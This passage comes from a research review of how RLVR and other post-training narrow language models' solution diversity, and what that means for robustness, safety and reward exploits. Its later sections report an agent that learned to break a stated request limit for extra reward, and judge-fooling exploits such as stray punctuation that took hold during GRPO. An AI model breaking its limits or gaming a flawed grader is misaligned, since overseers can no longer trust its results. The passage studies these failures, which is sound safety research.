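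Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation to represent a solution's opening. In one grade-school problem, a 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final number of cookies in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The version trained with RLVR never did so in 64 attempts, and mostly set up an equation instead. When given first calculations that a base model had found but its RLVR version no longer used, the RLVR version reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on grade-school problems and 71.3% on MATH-500. Longer solutions leave more room for later mistakes, so the trained model could fail to finish a solution as well as fail to start it.

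### Bringing back unused solutions

Asking the late PPO model for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125, on 100 problems with 64 attempts each. Sampling more randomly raised it to 0.127 but slightly lowered accuracy.

Zhou and Li had more success with earlier weights. Blending layers 20 to 28 of the final model with the same layers from step 50 raised coverage by 37%, to 0.152. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Taking half the attempts from the step-50 model and half from the final one raised coverage further, to 0.211, but lowered average accuracy to 16.1%.

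Old checkpoints are therefore a useful source of variety if developers keep them. But no method in these tests restored all of that variety. In a wider search over sampling settings with 320 attempts, the best coverage from the final model was 0.194, compared with 0.337 at step 50.

### Which stage narrows Olmo 3

RLVR is often the last of several training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks output diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Three lineages start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think and Instruct lineages go through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero lineage goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

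The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries and stories. They turned each final answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
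| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think, the reasoning lineage, lost most of its diversity in SFT and regained a little in reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss to the training data, about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from the narrowed Think model but used more varied sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. An early loss of diversity is therefore partly reversible, although this experiment cannot show whether old behaviour returned or the model learned new behaviour from the data.

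The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive because these models may have kept their variety only because training changed little about them. Their accuracy hardly changed either. On grade-school mathematics, they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also ran the Think models without their reasoning step. Accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and by 32 on geometry, but on almost every task the answers became no more varied. The narrowing therefore comes from the models' weights, not from reasoning before answering.

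### Removed errors and real narrowing

Diversity can fall partly because a model makes fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring diversity both among all outputs and among only the correct ones. If training lowers diversity by 0.20 among all outputs and by 0.12 among correct ones, then 60% of the drop is narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from the reduction in errors.

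The share of the drop in diversity that came from narrowing among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Someone who studied only the last of these could reasonably conclude that diversity fell mainly because wrong answers were removed, even though most of the loss on IFEval was among correct answers.

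Narrow models also gain less from majority voting over several answers. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, partly because Think was already at 93%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Does SFT or RL do the narrowing?

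Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Olmo 3 study. They drew 256 solutions per problem and grouped those with similar text. On AMC 2023, an American school competition, a small base model produced an average of 15.1 groups of correct solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 8.0, while SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 26.4. Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the number of correct groups to 16.8 and the number of wrong groups from 36.1 to 7.6, which is why this order of training works well for accuracy.

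Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown solutions from their solver and varied how many solutions it saw for each problem.

| Study | What it measured | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Diversity of final answers | 62% or 38% lower | Between 7% lower and 4% higher |
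| Matsutani and colleagues | Groups of correct solutions with similar text | 15.1 to 26.4 | 15.1 to 8.0, or 26.4 to 16.8 after SFT |
| Wu and colleagues | Problems solved within 256 attempts, total over six benchmarks | 101 gained, 50 lost | 48 gained, 112 lost |
| Zhou and Li | Share of all Countdown solutions | 0.471 with one example solution per problem, 0.766 with eight | 0.467 to 0.268 |

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and compared final answers, including stories and summaries, which have no single correct form. Matsutani and colleagues compared the reasoning on mathematics and coding problems. A model could learn many ways to reason while its final answers become more uniform.

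The count of groups is also biased in favour of SFT, because a model that solves more problems has more correct solutions to group, so the count can rise with accuracy alone. The count depends on text too, and Lee and colleagues found that differences in text are a poor guide to differences in strategy. The reductions under reinforcement learning are harder to explain away, since they occurred while accuracy was rising.

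The effect of SFT on variety also depends on the training examples, which can teach a model many solutions or only a few. In Zhou and Li's experiment, coverage rose with every increase in the number of example solutions.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on how varied a model's solutions are when it begins. Think already had little diversity before this stage and changed little, while Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's on grade-school mathematics alone. Zhou and Li also tested an Olmo 3 series and found that the entropy of the first calculation fell only about 10% during RLVR, from 1.27 to 1.14. When RLVR began directly from a Qwen base model and raised accuracy from 37.9% to 51.0%, the same measure fell by 30%.

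### Can falling pass@k hide new abilities?

Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at high k but dispute what Yue and colleagues inferred from it. For one problem with success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

times that increase. At k = 256 this factor is 256 when p is zero, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. A single success in eight rollouts therefore suggests that pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it has practically no room to raise pass@256. Meanwhile it continues to concentrate the policy and can lower success on other problems.

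In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Total scores also combined gains on some problems with losses on others. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems. The trained model solved 70 of these after two epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. By then it had also lost 152 problems that the base model could solve. Wu and colleagues' checkpoints show a similar pattern on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Their model had gained 16 problems and lost 24 by step 60, but had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

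Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's success rate stays the same and only one of 512 attempts succeeds, that success is equally likely to fall in the first 256 attempts or the last 256. With five successes, the chance that all fall in the last 256 is 3%. Only three of the 38 problems gained at epoch 20 had at least five successes, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five under the base model. The evidence that problems were lost is therefore stronger than the evidence that problems were gained.

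Experiments that change the training provide better evidence for new abilities. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their next method gave the most weight to such problems and none to problems with at least four successes. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO scored 46.7%. The new method's pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on every benchmark. These results come from one run per method.

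Even these gains may come partly from abilities the base model already had. If a model's pass@256 on a problem is 90%, it will fail all of eight rollouts 93% of the time. Problems that look unsolved after eight rollouts therefore include many that the model can solve but rarely does. The experiments show that reinforcement learning need not lower pass@256, but not that it creates new methods.

### Measuring which variety has gone

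To tell lost strategies from removed errors, Yu and colleagues track an effective number of strategies, calculated only from successful attempts with sound reasoning. If q(z) is the share of these attempts that use strategy z, the number is

N = exp(−Σ q(z) log q(z)).

Two equally common strategies give N = 2. If the split becomes 90/10, N falls to 1.38, so the model has kept 69% of its effective number of strategies even though both remain available. Yu and colleagues use "collapse" to mean concentration, not literal removal, because the softmax function generally leaves every output with some probability.

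In their experiments, an algorithm called GTPO drove token entropy nearly to zero within the first quarter of training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, but its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. GTPO also kept the smallest share of strategies at both model sizes. Across algorithms, models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this pattern is based on six results at one size and five at the other.

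They also checked a formula for how an update changes the entropy h of the next token:

Δh ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is each token's probability and Δz is the change in its raw score. Entropy falls when updates favour tokens that are already likely. The formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. But it works one token at a time, so it cannot show whether the tokens that lost probability belonged to an error, a rewording or a separate strategy.

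### Why disappearance is not removal

Zhou and Li's results matter directly for safety because they show that a behaviour that stops appearing in samples may still be in the model. They found 28 families that the PPO model had started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never started in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the final model completed these families 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50.

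More sampling would not have revealed these solution families. In another test, the researchers drew 1,024 attempts per problem and split them in half. Of the 337 families missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second. Repeated sampling consistently showed what the model did by itself, but not what it could do when given the first step.

If harmful behaviours work the same way, training could hide one without removing it. A user's message or a document could then supply the opening that the model no longer chooses, and later training could make the behaviour common again. An auditor would need to test for this separately. However, none of these studies tested a harmful behaviour. A Countdown solution also needs only about six to ten more tokens after its opening, and a longer behaviour has more chances to fail.

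Some behaviours may also be much harder to recover. In a broader set of 276 families that the final model never started, it completed the family only 8.7% of the time when given the opening. On 33 problems that the model had solved at step 50, it failed in all 2,048 attempts at step 275. These failures do not prove that it had lost the ability, because it gave no readable answer to these problems in the original test. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it completed the intended family 17.6% of the time.

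## Tests on changed inputs: are narrowed models less robust?

If the input includes the opening of a solution, a trained model may produce a solution that it no longer starts by itself. Text in the input can also push a model towards a wrong answer, and a model with few strategies may then have no other approach to try. The theorem on maximum-entropy training suggests that a variety of strategies should help when a change stops one of them from working, but only experiments can show whether this holds for language models.

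The ideal experiment would compare two models that are equally accurate on familiar problems and differ only in how many strategies they use. If the less varied model did worse on unfamiliar problems, narrowing would be the likely cause. Matching accuracy matters because a model that is better at familiar problems is often better at related ones, which could hide any harm from narrowing. The two models should also share a starting model and training data, since both affect what a model knows about unfamiliar problems.

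Pass@k at large k directly rewards variety, and it can fall even while single answers become more reliable, as in the earlier example of models A and B. Evidence of fragility in everyday use therefore has to come from single-attempt accuracy.

### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave questions about spatial relations to five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. In one test, a caption before the question stated a wrong answer. In another, the researchers wrote an incorrect beginning to the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there.

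False captions and planted reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the caption, or "but I think" to the planted reasoning, recovered part of the loss. Adding an "I'm not sure" option usually lowered accuracy further, so uncertainty alone does not explain the errors. One model, Vision-R1, chose that option for only 0.3% of questions with false captions.

These five models are fairly close to the ideal comparison because they share a starting model and have similar accuracy. They scored between 53.3% and 57.6% on 3DSRBench, a test of three-dimensional spatial relations, but the entropy of their answers ranged from 0.00002 for Vision-R1 to 10.8 for SpaceR. Planted reasoning pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero in Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the two models with the lowest entropy. The probability stayed relatively high in SpaceR and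 ViGoRL-Spatial, which had higher entropy. We would expect this pattern if narrowing caused fragility.

Other factors could explain the difference in robustness. The teams used different data and rewards, and both of the more robust models had training aimed at spatial tasks. SpaceR's entropy is also close to the maximum of about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. An entropy this high reflects probability spread over a huge number of irrelevant tokens, not a wide range of ways to solve the problem.

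The fragile models also followed their written reasoning more closely. Zhao and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each answer matched the reasoning before it, and the models that best resisted planted reasoning had the most mismatches. They compare these models to "stubborn experts" that trust what they see in the image and ignore the text. This protects the models' accuracy but makes their written reasoning a poor guide for anyone monitoring them.

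Within each model, answers with low entropy on the unaltered question were usually more likely to stay correct when the input changed. In pairs where one answer stayed correct after planted reasoning and the other did not, the one that stayed correct had the lower entropy 61% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. For false captions, the range was 49% to 71%. Easy questions probably explain much of this, since they tend to produce answers that are both confident and stable.

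Zhao and colleagues then trained the same starting model themselves, using GRPO on three mixtures of data. Entropy fell throughout training, but accuracy rose on every kind of question, including those with false captions and planted reasoning. In one mixture, each spatial or counting question had a 40% chance of including an added caption or a supplied opening to the reasoning, and half of these additions were true. The resulting model was nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. It also had lower entropy on these questions than the models trained without altered examples, so the model with the most concentrated answers was also the most robust to captions.

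Altered examples helped less against planted reasoning, and they did not keep the model's reasoning consistent with its answers. This consistency declined during training in all three mixtures, even on ordinary questions. Rewarding consistency restored it. But when the researchers combined this reward with altered examples, the model learned to follow true captions and true openings for easy reward instead of learning to tell true text from false. Random variation between runs was sometimes larger than the effect of the data mixture, so small differences between runs mean little.

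Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy, and their reasoning agreed with their answers more often. They still made the same kinds of mistake, such as redescribing a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. The test with planted reasoning differed slightly for these models because the researchers could only instruct them to begin with the false text. The results show that strong reasoning models need not be this fragile. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how varied the closed models' strategies were, so we cannot tell whether variety protects them.

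### Penalties that preserve more solutions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, changed how much variety training preserves and then tested the models at increasing distances from the training data. They varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty is the reverse KL divergence, and the main alternative is the forward KL divergence:

reverse KL = E_π [ log(π / π_ref) ], forward KL = E_π_ref [ log(π_ref / π) ],

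where π is the trained policy and π_ref is the starting one. The formulas differ in which model's outputs they average over. Suppose that the starting model uses two methods equally often, and training cuts one of them to 0.1%. The reverse KL is then 0.69 and can barely grow further, because the trained policy almost never samples the missing method. The forward KL is 2.76 and grows without limit as the method disappears.

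The researchers also tested the JS divergence and the α-divergence, a family that lies between the two KL penalties. For the forward KL and the JS divergence, the starting model first answered every training question eight times. If at least six answers were correct, the policy rehearsed that question, training only to keep giving probability to the starting model's correct answers. On the remaining questions, the policy trained for reward with no penalty.

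Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. The table shows scores on test questions from Bird, the dataset used in training; on Spider, another SQL dataset; and on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
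| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| None (DAPO) | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Standard training with GRPO lowered pass@16 by 7.3 points on Bird and 12.6 on Spider. Yet with one attempt, every trained model did at least as well on Spider as the starting model. GRPO therefore reduced the range of unfamiliar problems the model could solve in 16 attempts, but did not make its single answers less reliable.

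The reverse and forward KL models come closest to the ideal comparison. They were almost equal on Bird, both with one attempt and with 16, but the forward KL model was 6.4 points better on Spider with one attempt. It also wrote solutions in several styles, while the reverse KL model used only one. This variety might explain the gap on Spider, but so might rehearsal, which could preserve general knowledge of SQL whether or not the model uses several styles.

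Two other results suggest that variety is not the main reason. The α-divergence model had a lower pass@16 than the reverse KL model on both SQL datasets, but its single-attempt accuracy on Spider was 4.4 points higher. Li and colleagues also trained a model with both the reward and the JS penalty applied to all the training questions. It had the highest pass@16 of any trained model on Spider, 90.3%, but its single-attempt accuracy was only 71.8%, lower than GRPO's. It also did slightly worse on the familiar task, scoring 57.4% on Bird.

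The researchers also found that models from standard training solved only about 85% of the problems that the starting model had solved within eight attempts. The Spider scores are consistent with this. Pass@8 fell from 90.9% to 79.5% under GRPO, so the GRPO model can have solved at most 87% of the problems that the starting model solved. Chance accounts for part of the loss, because even an unchanged model would miss some of these problems in a second test. For example, a problem with a 10% success rate per attempt has only a 57% chance of being solved within eight attempts.

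Breadth did not always fall. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics instead, GRPO lowered the Llama model's average pass@k from 55.1% to 51.8% but raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 65.4% to 67.7%.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved other skills. If reinforcement learning made models fragile, we would expect those skills to get worse. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and the other by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of each kind.

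| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks without much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. One planning test, ACPBench, also inflates the gains in this column, because the starting model scored 10.7% on it and every trained model scored at least 65%. Without that test, the starting model averages 36.6%, SFT 37.5% and reinforcement learning 46.2%.

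SFT and reinforcement learning differ most on tasks that need little reasoning. On the instruction-following test IFEval, SFT cut accuracy from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%. In one example, a request for a resignation email, the SFT model's answer contained 158 tokens that the starting model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 in the reinforcement learning model's answer. Many of the 158 were reasoning words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Among more than 20 publicly available models, those trained with reinforcement learning also transferred their gains in mathematics to other tasks more consistently.

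This is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning makes models fragile in general. It is weaker evidence about narrowing, because Huan and colleagues did not measure diversity. SFT may even have produced the narrower model. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints, SFT removed much more variety from final answers than reinforcement learning did, although other studies found that SFT increased the variety of reasoning. If Huan and colleagues' SFT model was narrower, its poor transfer would support a link between narrowing and fragility.

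Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far training on a new task moves it from its starting point, measured by the forward KL divergence on that task. This explanation does not depend on diversity. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with SFT, and compared them at equal accuracy on the new task. Three of the tasks used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one used a robot-control model. Reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, while SFT eroded them.

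The researchers tested this idea in a small network that labelled images of digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies were equally accurate. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an unrelated set of images, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The researchers then calculated the perfectly accurate set of labels that was closest to the network's original behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends more on the behaviour a model learns than on the training algorithm.

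Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own outputs. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers changed it about as little as GRPO did. They also prove that, under certain conditions, training ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. In the earlier example of three methods, this policy would keep the 3:1 ratio between the two correct methods, but ordinary gradient ascent raised the ratio to about 10:1. The theorem relies on an idealised update, so it doesn't show that real training preserves variety.

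How far training moves a model is also different from how much it narrows the model. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often. If training shifts the split to 90/10, the forward KL divergence is 0.51. If training instead moves half of the probability to a wide range of new methods and leaves 25% on each old one, the divergence is 0.69. The second model is more varied but has moved further, so it would forget more under Shenfeld and colleagues' rule. They have not tested the rule on the largest models.

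Reinforcement learning can also repair some of the damage from SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed test. During SFT, accuracy under the changed rules peaked early and then declined, even though accuracy under the familiar rules kept rising. Reinforcement learning then recovered some of the lost accuracy, but rarely exceeded the early peak. It helped only when it started from SFT checkpoints that solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar problems.

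Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with standard mathematics training. Qwen-2.5-7B's average score on six unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 55.3 at its best SFT checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. Its score on familiar mathematics barely changed during reinforcement learning, from 62.5 to 62.9, so better mathematics alone does not explain the recovery. But the researchers did not track how varied the model's strategies were, so it could have become narrower or broader as it recovered.

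### Does safe behaviour survive the training?

Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour, and training on mathematics could weaken it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, tested eight models from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 or 32 billion parameters, six trained with RLVR and two with SFT. The researchers gave them 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks. Four covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful questions, and the fifth, BeaverTails, was a broad collection. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, and another model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

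On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points and left the harmfulness score almost unchanged. SFT raised the share by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

The average hides a difference between the starting models. Weighting the published rates by the number of prompts gives these changes:

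| Models | Change in the share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All six RLVR models | −3.2 points |
| Two trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −14.6 points |
| The other four | +2.4 points |
| Two SFT models | +24.8 points |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before RLVR, so it had few safeguards to lose. The 32-billion-parameter model started out much safer, but its rate of harmful answers on the same prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The claim that RLVR preserves safety is therefore too strong for the models that began with the best safeguards, although RLVR did much less harm than SFT.

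The comparison with SFT is also uneven. Both SFT models were ready-made 32-billion-parameter systems that had learned far more mathematics than the RLVR model of that size. They scored 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME 2024, while RLVR raised its model's score only from 13.3% to 16.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30. A model that has hardly changed will probably keep its safeguards. A better test is a 7-billion-parameter model that RLVR improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500. Its share of harmful answers rose by 2.6 points, but its average harmfulness score fell slightly.

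Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. Suppose that each way r of answering a prompt has a chance g(r) of earning the reward and a chance s(r) of being safe. The best policy under a reverse KL penalty of strength β then changes the average safety by

Cov(s, w) / E[w], with w = exp(g/β),

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. But the formula treats every prompt separately. It cannot predict how rewards for mathematics affect answers to harmful requests, because that depends on the parameters that the two kinds of answer share.

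The independence assumption fails when unsafe behaviour earns more reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within stated limits, but where it could earn more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent could get more work done by making more requests to an outside service than its instructions allowed. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on a mixture of tasks, a quarter of which contained such a conflict. After 128 updates, the agent broke the request limit and earned more reward by doing so in 97.9% of its attempts at that task.

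Training with a penalty for any violation made the agent safer, including on new kinds of task. On 32 such tasks, in which the evidence requirements changed partway through, the agent trained with the penalty finished safely 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for one trained on task reward alone. Both agents completed all of the real work, so capability doesn't explain the difference. Shen tested whether agents obeyed stated limits, not whether they refused harmful requests, so these results don't contradict the Amazon measurements. They do show that RLVR keeps a model safe only if the reward doesn't favour unsafe actions.

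### Does narrowing cause the fragility?

The most direct test is to add variety during training and see whether performance on unfamiliar problems improves. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally et al., ICML 2026) reports such a test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained only on logic puzzles and tested on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. SFT on puzzles raised pass@32 from 16% to 23%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 29%. But reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack. When the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions to which the reference model assigned low probability, backtracking returned and pass@32 reached 36%.

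Reinforcement learning thus improved transfer while narrowing the model's reasoning, and the more varied model transferred even better. This is the best evidence that narrowing hurts performance on unfamiliar problems. However, the gain is in pass@32, which directly rewards variety, so it does not show that single answers became more reliable.

Models that give more varied answers do not always generalise better. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on eight mathematics problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave more varied answers than the Qwen models, but gained only 3.9 points on unfamiliar science problems, compared with 7.0 and 10.5 for two Qwen models. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. When the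 researchers measured variety only among answers supported by sound reasoning, models with more variety generalised better.

The two families differ in both pretraining and diversity, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. Rahman and colleagues therefore changed how they prepared a Llama model. It learned much more from the same eight problems after further pretraining on mathematics and SFT on full reasoning traces, but not when the SFT after that pretraining used solutions without the reasoning.

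Judging by these experiments, narrowing probably reduces the number of unfamiliar problems a model can solve when it has many attempts, and training methods that preserve or reward variety can restore some of this breadth. The evidence that narrowing makes single answers fragile is much weaker. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model with the most breadth on Spider was not the most accurate with one attempt, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model most robust to false captions gave some of the least varied answers.

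Where single answers did become less reliable, the studies point to causes other than narrowing, either training that moved the model far from its original behaviour or reasoning that did not support the answer. Narrowing can accompany these problems without causing them. An experiment could still reveal a direct effect if it varied only the number of sound strategies and kept accuracy on familiar problems equal. Until then, developers should test a model under changed conditions to learn whether it will cope with them, because low entropy alone is a poor predictor.

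## Training runs with flawed rewards: do narrow models find fewer exploits?

Shen's agent learned to break its request limit because some of its attempts broke the limit and earned more reward. A narrower policy might never have broken the limit, in which case training could not have reinforced that behavior.

But the reward would still be flawed. Developers who see no exploit have little reason to repair it, and the next model they train on it may be larger, train longer or make more varied attempts. Because training strengthens common strategies fastest, an exploit that has become common can crowd out honest solutions and other exploits.

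### How the protection shrinks with scale

The chance that a training run samples an exploit at least once follows the pass@k formula, with rollouts in place of attempts. Suppose narrowing reduces an exploit's frequency from 1 in 100,000 rollouts to 1 in a million.

| Chance per rollout | Sampled within 76,800 rollouts | Sampled within 100 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | Almost certain (about 1,000 times) |
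| 1 in a million | 7% | Almost certain (about 100 times) |

Narrowing makes a large difference in the shorter run but almost none in the longer run, where even the rarer exploit turns up about 100 times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts, which gives a 99.5% chance of sampling the rarer exploit at least once. These figures assume that the exploit's probability stays constant. If it keeps falling during training, narrowing protects against it for longer.

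### Predicting which exploit comes first

An exploit rarely takes hold after appearing only once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how many appearances it takes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model grading each answer against the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as stray punctuation or an unsupported claim to be correct. In one run of 76,800 rollouts, the policy produced five such answers, and no exploit took hold.

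Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = (rollouts per step) × (propensity) × (false-acceptance rate).

The propensity is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that use the exploit, and the false-acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts it. Each step had 256 rollouts. In one run, an exploit with a propensity of 2.13% and a false-acceptance rate of 61% had an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded rollouts per step. Another exploit had a false-acceptance rate of 90% but a propensity of only 0.59%, so its exposure was about 1.4, and it took hold later.

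Exploits were too rare in the original model to test this prediction. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds the researchers tracked, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted exploits before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with exploits, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these doses across three starting models, so that every kind appeared once at each dose and the dose didn't depend on how easily the exploit fooled a judge.

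Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting models. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the last three had no planted exploits. An exploit counted as taking hold when its share of outputs, counting only wrong answers that the judge accepted, rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

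This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-acceptance rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five it led on neither factor. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two exploits, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which the exploit with higher exposure ranked lower on one of the two factors. The exploit with higher exposure again took hold first in every run.

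The timing followed exposure too. Each exploit took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded rollouts, so an exploit with half the exposure took about twice as long. On the researchers' fitted line, an exploit with an exposure of 4 takes hold at step 67. If narrowing cut its propensity to a tenth, it would take hold at about step 720 on the same line. A 300-step run would then look safe only because it ended too early. The step-720 figure is an extrapolation, since no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold first in the main runs.

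Lyu and colleagues varied how often the policy produced particular exploits, not how diverse its solutions were. Their results therefore support the mechanism by which narrowing could protect a model, but don't show that narrowing does protect one. All the runs used one small model, and the 12 successful predictions came from only three starting checkpoints. Exposure was only slightly better than the false-acceptance rate at separating all the exploits that took hold from all those that did not. Given one exploit of each kind, exposure ranked the pair correctly 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-acceptance rate.

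### Why hard prompts matter

Exploits became common only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit became common on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

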